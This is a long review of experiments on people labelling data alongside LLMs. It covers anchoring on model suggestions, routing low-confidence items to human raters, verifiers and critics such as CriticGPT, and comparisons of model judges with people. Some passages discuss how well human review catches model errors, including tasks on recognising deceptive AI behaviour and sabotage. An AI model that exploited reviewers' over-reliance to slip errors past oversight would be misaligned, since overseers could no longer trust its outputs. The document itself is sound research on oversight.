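One theme in the New York codebook was "Basing decisions on data", for speakers who had considered research or evidence before deciding about the vaccine. The control group's majority applied it to 4 of the 200 quotations. Suppose GPT-4 applied it to 18, including those four. Its precision is then 4/18, its recall is 4/4, and its F1 is 0.36. The majority of the annotators who saw GPT-4's list applied the theme to 19 quotations. If 15 of these were among GPT-4's 18, its precision is 15/18, its recall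 is 15/19, and its F1 is 0.81. The counts for GPT-4 are assumed, but they reproduce the paper's F1 scores for this theme. GPT-4's answers are the same in both calculations, so the difference in F1 comes entirely from the reference labels.

Across all 20 themes, GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of annotators who had seen its list. Llama's averages were 0.44 and 0.79. GPT-4's scores differed most on "Health Education & Support" (0.20 and 0.76), a theme that it and the unassisted annotators apparently interpreted differently. On discussion of life after the pandemic, GPT-4 scored 0.81 against the control group's labels and no higher against those of the annotators who had seen its list.

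The suggestions could also have changed the findings of a vaccination study. Of three personal motives, considering data was the rarest in the control labels but tied for second in the assisted labels.

These results don't show that the assisted labels were worse. The control labels are majority votes by crowdworkers, whose agreement in a trial round was low to medium, and GPT-4 may well have identified themes that they missed. But GPT-4's score of 0.79 is not evidence that it was right, because its own suggestions had shaped the labels it was scored against.

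The usual safeguards did not reveal the problem. Each annotator's set included two comprehension checks. The overall failure rate was 11.6% and did not change significantly when annotators saw suggestions. The researchers took these checks from quotations on which nearly everyone had agreed in the trial round (13 or 14 of 15 annotators in the New York data). Such questions can identify annotators who are not reading, but not those who read carefully and defer to the model whenever the answer is unclear. In the New York data, annotators who saw suggestions also reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task.

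### When the suggestion is wrong

To find over-reliance, researchers need to separate the items the model got right from those it got wrong. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) did this in *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels*, where crowdworkers saw no model output, only the model's label, or the label and the model's explanation of it. According to an article of the same title by Megagon Labs, the company laboratory behind the study, one task was to detect the stance of a text, and the other was to judge whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, using pairs from the standard dataset SNLI.

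When the model was right, annotators were more accurate when they saw more of its output. When it was wrong, seeing its label made them less accurate, and adding the explanation made no difference. Across all SNLI items, annotators did best with both label and explanation, presumably because the model was usually right. On the stance task, the three groups did not differ significantly.

Whether suggestions help on balance therefore depends on how often they are right. Suppose that a correct suggestion raises human accuracy by *g* points, a wrong one lowers it by *l* points, and the model is right on a share *q* of the items that people see. The average change is

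q × g − (1 − q) × l

Suppose *g* is 10 and *l* is 20. Suggestions then add 7 points if the model is right 90% of the time and subtract 5 if it is right half the time.

This calculation raises a problem for the pipeline that Wang and colleagues propose. A second model, the verifier, scores each of the first model's labels, and people relabel only the items with the lowest scores. If the verifier works, the first model is wrong most often on these items, so its labels are most likely to mislead annotators there. A project that sends people only doubtful items therefore has good reason to hide the model's labels from them.

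Some wrong suggestions are also easier to spot than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 crowdworkers check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct, but the researchers had written the suggestions by hand to control the errors. Each participant saw ten tables, and the last seven counted towards the score. Four of those seven had wrong suggestions, so accepting every suggestion would have given a score of 43%. Participants averaged about 67%.

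Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the codebook's rules about which emissions count. Such review seems to remove most slips but leave most errors of interpretation, which is a concern for chatbot grading, where a wrong grade seldom looks like a typing mistake. But the experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so participants may have missed some errors because the rules were difficult rather than because they trusted the AI. One suggestion was correct for a reason that took specialist knowledge to see, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

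About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong suggestions. Sceptics rejected more correct ones but were more accurate overall. This pattern remained after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent, but the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may differ in other ways.

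### Whether experts resist better

Crowdworkers may be easier to sway than specialists, as the MIT researchers note. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, tested four international policy experts who analysed interviews about AI policy in India. The experts first listed topics, then assigned topics to paragraphs in other interviews.

Two of the four experts worked unaided and found 14 and 21 topics, which they merged into 27. The other two started from 22 topics proposed by GPT-4. They ended up with 14 and 12 topics, mostly GPT-4's, and merged them into 12. All four then agreed on a final list of 20. Five of those topics, including civil society advocacy, did not appear in GPT-4's list in any form. Another of the five was policing and surveillance, which the experts firmly defended even though it covered only about 6% of the material. If all four had started from GPT-4's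 list, some of the five might never have come up.

For the topic-assignment task, each expert labelled one interview unaided and another with GPT-4's labels filled in. Their average agreement with GPT-4, measured by kappa, was 0.44 without its labels and 0.72 with them. Agreement rose for all four experts, but by very different amounts. One went from 0.60 to 0.62 and another from 0.29 to 0.84. The paper reports an extremely small p-value, but the calculation is based on the number of paragraphs, and only four people took part. The result is good evidence that these experts anchored on the model's labels, but weak evidence about experts in general. It also can't establish whether they anchored less than crowdworkers would have, because that would require both groups to label the same items.

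The task in *MQM Re-Annotation*, like the MIT task, had no correct answers. A Google team gave professional translators a colleague's error marks, mixed with some that were almost certainly false. To make the false marks, the team picked words that three earlier annotators had all left unmarked and marked them as major errors. The translators could delete or change any mark, and the researchers expected them to leave almost none of the false ones untouched. On average, they left 12.8% untouched in Chinese-to-English translations and 24.8% in English-to-German ones.

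Here, too, individuals differed widely. The median translator kept 8.8% of the false marks in the first language pair and 13.5% in the second, but one kept 78.8%. Professional experience evidently helps most people but not everyone, and a project with only two or three annotators could easily include someone who keeps most of the false marks. The test used one document in each language pair, so the exact rates are uncertain.

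### Translation, where suggestions have worked better

When the same translators edited error marks made by automatic systems, they left 48% unchanged, compared with 62% to 67% of another person's marks. Nobody had told them where the marks came from, so they were apparently responding to the quality of the marks. They also marked about two new errors for each one that the systems had marked, so they did not assume that unmarked text was correct.

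In an earlier experiment, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024, *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*) hired 21 professional translators to evaluate English-to-German translations. GEMBA, a program built on GPT-4, marked likely errors. It tended to mark too much, because translators can delete a false mark faster than they can find a missed error. The translators corrected the marks and then scored each segment of text from 0 to 100.

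The suggestions influenced the results. Translators working without them marked 0.45 errors per segment, while those with them marked 1.63, close to GEMBA's own 1.51. The average score was 81.8 without suggestions and 76.7 with them. Agreement between translators was also higher with suggestions, with a correlation of 0.53 for the scores instead of 0.38. Zouhar and colleagues take this agreement as a sign of quality, since people alone assigned the scores. But it is weak evidence of it, because the translators had all just worked through the same marks, and a shared source can produce agreement by itself (see the previous section).

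Two other results are better evidence. The researchers inserted nonsense into some translations at places where GEMBA showed no error. Translators who saw GEMBA's suggestions marked the nonsense 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those who worked without them. Over-reliance would have produced the opposite result. The assisted scores also correlated better with separate expert annotations of the same translations. Unassisted translators did better on one check, scoring the damaged version below the original in 86% of cases, compared with 76% for assisted translators.

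The Google team found a similar benefit. It built reference annotations by having people revise human annotators' marks, without any automatic system. Translators who had edited automatic marks matched these references better than translators who had started from unmarked text in every comparison but one, which was a tie.

The form of the suggestions is probably part of the reason they did less harm here than in the MIT experiment. GPT-4's theme labels were complete answers to the annotator's question. An error mark directs the translator to a few words, which a fluent reader can check against the source, and the translator still has to decide on a score.

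The method can still favour particular systems. The translators who saw suggestions ranked a GPT-4 translation system first, as did GEMBA, which runs on the same model. Zouhar and colleagues treat this result as a sign of bias, although GPT-4 may have been the best system, and suggest taking the marks from two different models. They also advise against using assisted annotations to test automatic metrics, because the scoring would be circular, as in the MIT experiment.

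More recent models still mark different errors from people. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, published by Apple researchers in October 2026, compared four models from 2025 and 2026 with professional annotators. On a public test set, two people's error marks matched with an F1 of 0.51, while the models matched people at 0.39 to 0.44. The gap was much wider for minor errors, at 0.33 between people and 0.12 to 0.17 between models and people. The people and models annotated separately, so the study did not measure anchoring. But if annotators rely on such a model's marks, they are most likely to be misled on minor errors, which increasingly decide which system ranks higher as translation improves.

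### How much time suggestions save

Speed is a common reason for showing annotators a model's labels, and it was largely why Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) did so in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*. Two annotators judged which of 24 emotions and other qualities applied to short Polish texts. They first corrected DeepSeek-V3's labels on 40 texts, and agreed with each other and with the model 70% to 80% of the time. When they then worked without seeing the model's labels, agreement was slightly lower and the work took about 50% longer. The team therefore continued to show annotators the model's labels for the next 160 texts.

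| Study | What annotators saw | Change in time compared with no suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, New York | list of GPT-4's themes | +44% |
| The same | GPT-4's themes highlighted | +22% |
| The same, Boston | list of GPT-4's themes | +17% |
| Choi and colleagues | topics filled in | −57% |
| Langner and colleagues | 24 yes-or-no labels filled in | −33% |
| Zouhar and colleagues | error marks | −10% |
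| *MQM Re-Annotation* | error marks | −12% and −2% |

The assisted groups took longer, although the MIT researchers had predicted that suggestions would speed them up. Part of the extra time may have come from rating how helpful the suggestions were for every quotation, which the control group did not have to do. Annotators worked faster with highlighted labels than with a list because they did not have to copy the labels across.

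Zouhar and colleagues emphasise a larger saving than the one in the table, from 71 to 31 seconds per error mark. The model had placed most of those marks, so dividing the time by the number of marks counts the model's work as the translator's. The time per segment fell only from 58 to 52 seconds.

The large time savings come from the smallest studies. Choi and colleagues measured speed for three people, after excluding one who was delayed by interruptions. The expert whose labels moved least towards GPT-4's sped up the most, from 87 to 330 words a minute (on different interviews), so people may not work faster simply because they accept the labels they see.

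In the study by Langner and colleagues, the small drop in agreement is weak evidence that little was lost. The texts had no reference labels, the annotators had no definitions of the emotions, and shared suggestions inflate agreement. The two annotators had also already spent a round correcting the model, so their blind labels may reflect what they had learned from it. A stronger test would have different people label the same texts with and without the model's suggestions, then count how often the assisted labels moved towards the model's.

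### Remedies that researchers have tested

Several simple remedies have done little. Disclosing that the suggestions came from an AI had little effect in the MIT experiment, and explanations did not keep wrong labels from misleading the crowdworkers in Wang and colleagues' study. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth. It made no difference, though a larger bonus might work better.

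Beck and colleagues also tested whether early suggestions affect how carefully people check later ones. Half of the participants saw three wrong suggestions at the start, and the others saw three correct ones. Afterwards both groups caught errors at about the same rate. In the study by Zouhar and colleagues, however, translators became warier after planted errors, accepting 84% of suggested marks in the document before one of the errors and 73% in the document after it. A few deliberate mistakes may therefore make people more careful, but only for a short time.

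When participants had to type in the right answer to reject a suggestion, they rejected fewer suggestions than participants who only had to click "incorrect". As a result, they let more wrong suggestions pass and overturned fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other group, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for who the participants were and how long they took. Requiring a typed correction would be a poor choice for a project that is worried about accepting wrong labels. The next section covers Google DeepMind's tests of ten assistance conditions.

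### Judging first, or choosing between two outputs

Two more ambitious designs change what annotators see before they decide. Both have been used in real projects, but the papers describing them do not compare them with ordinary suggestions.

*WhoSaidIt*, a paper from Duolingo, cites the MIT experiment and Choi and colleagues as reasons for hiding the model's label from annotators in the first round. The task is to infer facts about a speaker, such as age group or diet, from a short text. An expert then adjudicates, reviewing a random sample and only selected disagreements with the model. If a case remains unclear, the annotator's label stands unless there is clear evidence against it.

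This prevents the model's answer to an item from anchoring the first label. The expert still sees both answers and could be swayed by the model's, though the rule in favour of the annotator makes this less likely. The model can also influence labels through the codebook. Before the final round of labelling, GPT-4o helped identify patterns in sample texts, and experts worked these into the guidelines that the annotators followed.

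Having annotators judge each item before they see the model's label loses most of the time savings, because they do the whole task before they get any help. But if they can then revise their answers, the project can keep both versions and count how often they switch to the model's label. On items with a known answer, it can also count how many of those switches were mistakes. The project can still use the first, blind labels to score the model.

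*Double Triangle Annotation* saves annotators more work by sending them only the fields on which two models disagree. The models transcribe entries from old French medical directories, and the system accepts matching answers without review, as it did for more than 85% of 13,595 fields. For the rest, a reviewer sees the original image and both transcriptions. Having no single suggestion to accept may well reduce anchoring, but two wrong answers could still draw a reviewer away from the correct one.

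The larger risk lies in the fields that nobody reviews. The paper assumes that the two models make independent errors, so that the chance of both being wrong is at most the product of their error rates. For one pair of models this gives

0.087 × 0.044 ≈ 0.004

or fewer than one field in 250. Independence is a reasonable approximation for misread letters and numbers. It is much less safe for tasks that need interpretation. In the MIT experiment, GPT-4 and Llama matched each other's themes with an average F1 of 0.62, well above the 0.47 and 0.44 that they scored against unassisted people. If two models share a reading that people would reject, they will agree, and the reviewer will never see the item.

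As a check on this, a random selection of the agreed fields goes to a person. The paper's accuracy test covered about 380 fields from one directory page. After the first round of human corrections, the word error rate was 3.0% for one system and 0.8% for the other, and a final review brought it down to 0.3%. Part of the 3.0% came from a reviewer accidentally leaving an entire entry blank. No reviewers in the test worked from a single model's output, so these figures measure the whole pipeline's accuracy, not how much the second output reduced anchoring.

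## Experiments that split the cases between model and people

In the experiments described so far, people looked at every item. Routing leaves most items to the model and sends people only the ones it has probably got wrong. This can save far more labour than suggested labels do, and a label that people never see can't anchor them. But a project has to pick the items before it knows which labels are wrong. Most projects pick them by the model's confidence.

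### How routing by confidence works

Usually, as the first section describes, a project uses items with reference labels to set a confidence threshold. It keeps the model's labels above that threshold and has people label the rest. The confidence score may be the model's own estimate or a second model's. It can also come from repeated sampling, where the model labels each item many times. The most common answer becomes the label, and the share of runs that gave it becomes the confidence. If 40 of 50 runs call a sentence accurate, the label is "accurate" and the confidence is 0.8.

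Routing changes accuracy only on the items that people label, so the gain over using the model alone is

gain = s × (h − m)

Here s is the share of items that go to people, and h and m are the accuracy of people and of the model on those items. Suppose people receive 20% of the items and get 75% of them right, while the model would have gotten 60% right. Overall accuracy then rises by 0.2 × 0.15, or 3 percentage points.

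The model's confidence must be calibrated, so that low scores mark items on which m really is low. People must also make different errors from the model, because if they struggle with the same items, h falls along with m. They don't have to be better than the model overall, and in the studies below they are usually worse.

### The Google DeepMind experiment

The clearest success comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), which tested routing on fact-checking. The sample was 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority vote became the reference label.

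The model judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained on human fact-checks. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left about 33 on average. The confidence score was the share of these outputs that gave the most common verdict. It ranged from 0.5 to 1 because there were only two possible verdicts.

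The team then had 475 crowdworkers rate the same sentences without AI assistance. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. The best results came from sending people the 280 sentences on which the model's confidence was 0.62 or lower.

| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 low-confidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority vote of raters | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Model and raters, with routing | 89.3% | 71.3% |

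Both conditions held. The model's accuracy fell steeply as its confidence fell, while the raters' accuracy fell much less. The formula reproduces the result:

280 / 1,918 × (0.713 − 0.605) = 0.016

That is about 30 more correct labels. To get them, the project would need about 1,500 human ratings, at the study's average of 5.5 per sentence.

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which probably makes the gain look somewhat larger than it would be on new data. They acknowledge this. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the model alone, so the result doesn't depend on one particular value.

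### What to show people on the hard cases

The low-confidence sentences are a difficult place to offer help, because the assistant is less accurate there than the people it is assisting. Jain and colleagues compared ten conditions, each with its own group of about 72 raters. One group worked unaided. Eight saw different parts of the model's output:

- search results, meaning the model's queries and the pages it found
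- evidence, meaning the quotations it had selected, always shown with the search results
- reasoning, meaning its explanation for each claim
- judgements, meaning its verdict on the sentence, along with its verdicts on the separate claims if the reasoning was shown
- its confidence in the overall verdict

The tenth group saw a "debate" between two outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

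The researchers measured over-reliance by checking whether assisted raters did worse than unassisted ones on sentences the model got wrong. Under-reliance meant that raters gave the wrong answer even though the model had the right one.

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where it was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
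| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same with reasoning and judgements | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.)

Evidence alone helped raters when the model was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and judgements helped more when the model was right but did a lot of harm when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Judgements also caused over-reliance when they came with a confidence score but no reasoning. Raters who saw only the overall verdict also did somewhat worse when the model was wrong. That drop was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that giving raters only the verdict is safe.

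Neither search results alone nor the debate made much difference, perhaps because raters ignored them. The debate had twice as much text as the next longest condition, and the team had not trained the model to argue both sides.

Evidence may be safer partly because a wrong verdict can rest on good quotations, and a rater who reads them without the model's conclusion can still reach the right one. The overall advantage of evidence is less certain than the harm from judgements. Its p-value of 0.023 was the lowest of nine comparisons with the unaided group, but a standard correction for nine comparisons would require about 0.006. The over-reliance on judgements shown with reasoning would easily remain significant after such a correction.

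As in the study by Beck and colleagues, money did not solve the problem of over-reliance. Jain and colleagues offered raters a bonus equal to an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy. The bonus raised unassisted raters' accuracy on the sentences the model got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, but raters who saw the model's reasoning and judgements still relied on them too much.

### How much the evidence added to the 91.3%

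To get enough ratings for a majority vote, the team ran another round in which everyone saw the search results and evidence. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and routing with these votes reached 91.3% accuracy overall. The paper compares this with 89.3% in the first round and attributes the difference to the evidence.

But this round was open to people who had taken part in the earlier ones, and they may have improved with practice. A later round suggests that they had. Unassisted individuals now averaged 82.7% on the full set, compared with 75.1% at the start. (The improvement in majority votes is harder to judge, because the paper gives the first-round figure as 80.6% in one passage and 84.7% in another.)

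| Round | What raters saw | Accuracy with routing |
|---|---|---|
| First | no assistance | 89.3% |
| Evidence round | search results and evidence | 91.3% |
| Later round | no assistance | 90.3% |
| Later round | search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Later round | the same with reasoning and judgements | 89.3% |
| Later round | all of this and the model's confidence | 88.9% |

The last four rows are the fairest comparison, because those groups worked at the same time and were drawn from the same pool. In that comparison, evidence added 0.2 points, or about four sentences, and had no significant effect on the hard cases. The fullest assistance lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

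Practice could therefore account for about half of the two-point rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of the rest may come from the number of votes, since the later round had only 3.6 ratings per sentence and larger panels tend to be more accurate. In one dataset in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), leftover ratings had given the unassisted panels about seven answers per question and the assisted panels about three. This imbalance reversed the apparent effect of assistance until the team removed the extra answers.

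Routing still improved on the model alone in the later round, by 2.6 points. The evidence that showing people quotations helps is much weaker and applies mainly to raters new to the task.

### Smaller gains in the follow-up studies

Two later studies, both led by Rishub Jain, who also worked on the DeepMind paper, tried routing on a wider range of tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used GPT-5-mini and questions about science, facts, long documents and deception. They set the thresholds on 40% of the questions and tested them on the other 952. The model was right on 68.9% of these, and the raters' majority answer was right on 49.9%. The best routing rules were right on 69.3%, or four more questions than the model alone.

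People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items, so a perfect rule for assigning items could have gained far more than 0.4 points. But between 93% and 99% of items stayed with the model, and its confidence was too similar on right and wrong answers to show where people would help. By the paper's own calculation, a study of this size also had little chance of detecting such a small effect.

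Shi and colleagues collected 3,957 items and had 416 crowdworkers judge them. The tasks included checking facts, spotting unsafe plans and recognising deceptive behaviour by an AI system. People and models were much closer here, with panels of three people right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
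| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

A perfect router would choose whichever answer was right and reach 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%. A real router also sends people some items from the lower left cell, where they replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Its accuracy is the model's accuracy, plus the share of all items on which it sends people an error that they correct, minus the share on which it sends them a correct answer that they get wrong. A router can send people many of the 12.7% of items that they would correct and still be less accurate than the model alone, if it sends them slightly more items from the 15.5% that they would get wrong.

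The team tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and pairing of people with a model. For each combination, they picked the routing rule with the best test results, which favours routing. Even so, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the model alone, whichever was better. This is a demanding comparison, because in a real project it may not be clear in advance which will do better.

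The failure is compatible with the DeepMind result. Jain and colleagues fitted a threshold to a single task and based confidence on dozens of runs, whereas Shi and colleagues fitted their thresholds on several tasks together and used only five runs for their repeated-sampling measure. Routing may need more task-specific tuning than a general-purpose rule can provide.

### Help that removes useful disagreement

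The follow-up studies also tested model assistance for raters. Xu and colleagues showed raters the model's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on questions where the model's confidence was low. Raters' individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The increase was 17.4 points where the model was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, and only the first was statistically significant. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but the raters did no worse on the model's errors than they had without help, so the result doesn't meet Jain and colleagues' definition.

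The results from Shi and colleagues do meet it. They compared two kinds of help with unassisted work:

| | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers from Sonnet, accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Subtasks prepared by Gemini, accuracy where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the subtasks, because people did better where the model was right. A team that looked only at overall accuracy would think the subtasks had improved its review, even though people corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. The researchers can't show that they assigned raters to the conditions at random, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

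Both methods were meant to keep people thinking for themselves. The three candidates appeared in random order without confidence scores, but when the model's top candidate was wrong and another was right, raters rarely picked the right one. On two of the datasets, raters who chose a listed answer in these cases picked the right one only 11% and 16% of the time. In the subtask method, the model was supposed to leave steps to people when it was uncertain. On a dataset about cultural knowledge, it filled in 96% of the steps, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

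Splitting a task can also produce subtasks that leave out the original question. In Xu and colleagues' version, GPT-5-mini divided a conversation into parts, people answered the doubtful ones, and the model assembled a final answer. When the task was to detect deception in a conversation about gardening, the subtasks were about gardening instead of deception. The final answers were wrong on all 17 low-confidence deception items in the test set, while majority votes by unassisted people were right on nine of them.

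### Good calibration is not enough

A perfectly calibrated model can be useless for routing. If a model assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time, its confidence matches its accuracy exactly, but doesn't help decide which items to send to a person. Routing also requires confidence to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

Researchers measure how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In the study by Shi and colleagues, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. For GPT-5-mini on Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, it was about 0.5, so the scores were useless for routing cases.

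Projects often recalibrate a model by adjusting its confidence scores to match its accuracy on a labelled sample. This can lower a score of 90% to 70% for items the model gets right 70% of the time, but it normally leaves the items ranked in the same order. Xu and colleagues reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 18 to 8 points this way, but routing gained only 0.4 points.

A threshold chosen on a small sample can also fail on new data. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tests routing from a cheap model judge to a stronger one, without people. The threshold was the lowest that kept accuracy within one point of the stronger judge's on a small labelled sample. On one benchmark, this sample had 78 items and happened to be easier than the rest. The threshold then sent on only 16% of the test items, and accuracy fell 17 points short. One answer in 78 is 1.3 points, so the sample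 was too small to measure a one-point margin. The paper recommends using a few hundred labelled items from the data that the system will judge.

A stricter threshold catches more errors but also sends people more labels that are already correct. In a test with Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) compared using the language model's uncertainty alone with combining several signals. The combination raised the share of errors sent to review from about 68% to 87%, but it cut the share of cases decided automatically from more than half to about 21%. A project that adopted routing to save labour might reasonably reject the combination for that reason.

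### Verifiers and critics

The pipeline by Wang, Kim and colleagues uses a verifier, rather than the model's own confidence, to choose which labels people re-check. The verifier needs training, as does the small machine-learning program that an earlier method, CDI, uses to detect a language model's errors. CDI often needs new labelled data for each task.

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ACT as Human*, prompt an existing model to criticise the labels instead of training one to do it. They tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 on classifying images and short texts and on answering questions about medical scans. The critic that found errors best was usually a different model from the annotator. The team replaced the most doubtful 10% to 34% of the model's labels with people's labels, then trained small classifiers on the combined set. On five of the six datasets, these classifiers came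 within two points of ones trained entirely on human labels.

This probably overstates what a working project would get. The calculation treats human labels as correct, so it leaves out the mistakes reviewers make when they get tired or defer to the model. The researchers also set the amount of review equal to the model's true error rate, which a project with unlabelled data would not know.

Shi and colleagues tested trained verifiers on harder judgements, using the open model Qwen 3.5 9B. Some verifiers used the model's internal activations, and others were versions of the model trained to predict whether its answers were right. None consistently beat whichever did better alone, people or the model.

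A verifier can also change labels without a person. In *AI Annotation Orchestration*, Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash label tutors' messages by teaching technique, then check their own labels or another model's. Checking raised agreement with the reference labels (kappa) by 58% overall, although some pairings of models lowered it. But Gemini had helped to make the reference labels. It and one researcher labelled all 1,881 messages, and where they differed, an outside reviewer chose between the two labels without knowing which was the model's. The final labels match Gemini's on about 88% of messages, so the benchmark may favour verifiers that apply the codebook as Gemini does.

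#### CriticGPT

OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) is an early example of a critic that helps people directly. OpenAI trained it from GPT-4 to comment on faults in ChatGPT's code. *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that reviewers with its help outperformed unassisted reviewers 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The accompanying paper, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), found that evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring errors.

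CriticGPT also invented bugs, which could mislead a reviewer. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone but reported fewer invented ones. Jain and colleagues cite this as a case in which people could not raise the team's performance above the AI's. That is fair for bugs caught, but removing false alarms is also useful, especially when someone has to investigate each one.

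The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". Human reviewers can therefore also be confidently wrong, and a critic can point them back to work they would otherwise consider finished.

### Errors above the threshold

Routing can't correct an error on which the model is confident, because nobody checks it. In the DeepMind experiment, the model got about 236 of the 1,918 sentences wrong. About 111 of these errors were among the 280 sentences that went to people, but the other 125 or so, more than half, were among the 1,638 that did not. Even if people had labelled all 280 sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have been only 93.5%.

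Raising the threshold would have sent people more of these errors, but also many sentences that the model usually got right. The model was right on 92% of the sentences above 0.62, far more often than the raters were overall. Replacing its answers with theirs on all of those sentences would have introduced more errors than it removed.

Repeated sampling measures how consistently a model answers, but a model that misunderstands a codebook may make the same mistake in every run. An unusual word or a badly scanned page might produce varied answers and a low confidence score, while a rule that the model always misreads can produce 50 identical wrong answers and a confidence of 1. A project that checked only low-confidence items would then miss this mistake in the rest of the data and be falsely reassured about its codebook.

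A random sample of the confident labels can reveal this. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (Babaeipour, Charest and Wright, 2026), a model adjudicated annotations of clinical trial documents, and people reviewed its low-confidence decisions as well as a random sample. Such a sample has to be large enough to find errors. If 5% of the confident labels were wrong, a random sample of 20 would contain no errors about 36% of the time. Some auditing methods, covered in a later section, can guarantee a limit on the errors that remain.

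### What stronger models leave for people

People can correct a model only where it is wrong, so its error rate limits how much they can add. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5-mini was right on 98.3% of the questions, and majority votes of unassisted people were right on 81.7%. Perfect routing could have added at most 1.7 percentage points, so Xu and colleagues left the dataset out of their routing tests.

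Their 8.9% and Shi and colleagues' 12.7% come from different tasks, so the difference doesn't show that people are becoming more useful as models improve. Shi and colleagues chose tasks that are difficult for models, accepting only those on which a screening model scored below 70%. They rejected several safety benchmarks that models had nearly solved, including one on finding hidden backdoors in code, where the score was 95.8%. The share would be much smaller than 12.7% in ordinary grading where the model is nearly always right.

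Fewer errors also make routing harder. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time, and a very good router finds half of its errors by sending people 5% of the items. The model is then right on 80% of those items. If people are right on 85%, the gain is

0.05 × (0.85 − 0.80) = 0.0025

or a quarter of a point. If the items are hard for people too and they are right on only 75%, routing loses a quarter of a point. A small mistake in estimating human accuracy decides whether the review helps or harms.

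All three routing studies used crowdworkers, and specialists might correct errors that crowdworkers could not. Even when people are less accurate than a model, they may be worth including because they tend to make different errors. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and models, compared with 0.60 between those of Sonnet and Gemini. Adding people to either model offered more potential corrections than adding the other model did. Xu and colleagues found a similar division in deception tasks, where people noticed manipulation and signs of everyday fraud, while the model was better at technical threats and at sabotage hidden in routine operations. A router that recognised the type of problem might use these differences better than one that relies on confidence. Shi and colleagues tried this by having a language model judge from an item's content whether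 people were likely to do better. This router found more of the useful human corrections than one based on repeated sampling, but it also overrode more of the model's correct answers.

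## Studies comparing model judges with human raters

A project that lets a model grade everything needs evidence that the model's grades can replace people's. In the usual study, people and the model label the same sample separately, and the researchers report how well the two sets of labels match, as accuracy against the majority vote, an F1 score, a correlation or a kappa. Chehbouni and colleagues describe this as a test of convergent validity, in which a new measure counts as valid if it correlates with an older one that researchers already trust. Such a study can show that a model reproduces a particular group's labels on a particular kind of material, but not that those labels were right.

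*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) argues that there is no established criterion for deciding whether a model with an F1 of 0.6 against the majority label is good enough to replace a human annotator. A human annotator wouldn't score 1 either, because people also disagree with the majority.

In some studies, the human raters and the model judge did different tasks. SummEval is a standard set of machine-written summaries. Its human raters saw five summaries side by side and scored each from 1 to 5. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how later papers asked model judges about fluency on this set. One used a scale of 1 to 3, another used 1 to 100, and a third asked which of two summaries was more fluent. Poor agreement with the human ratings in such a study may come from the different instructions rather than the judge.

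### Why results differ between tasks

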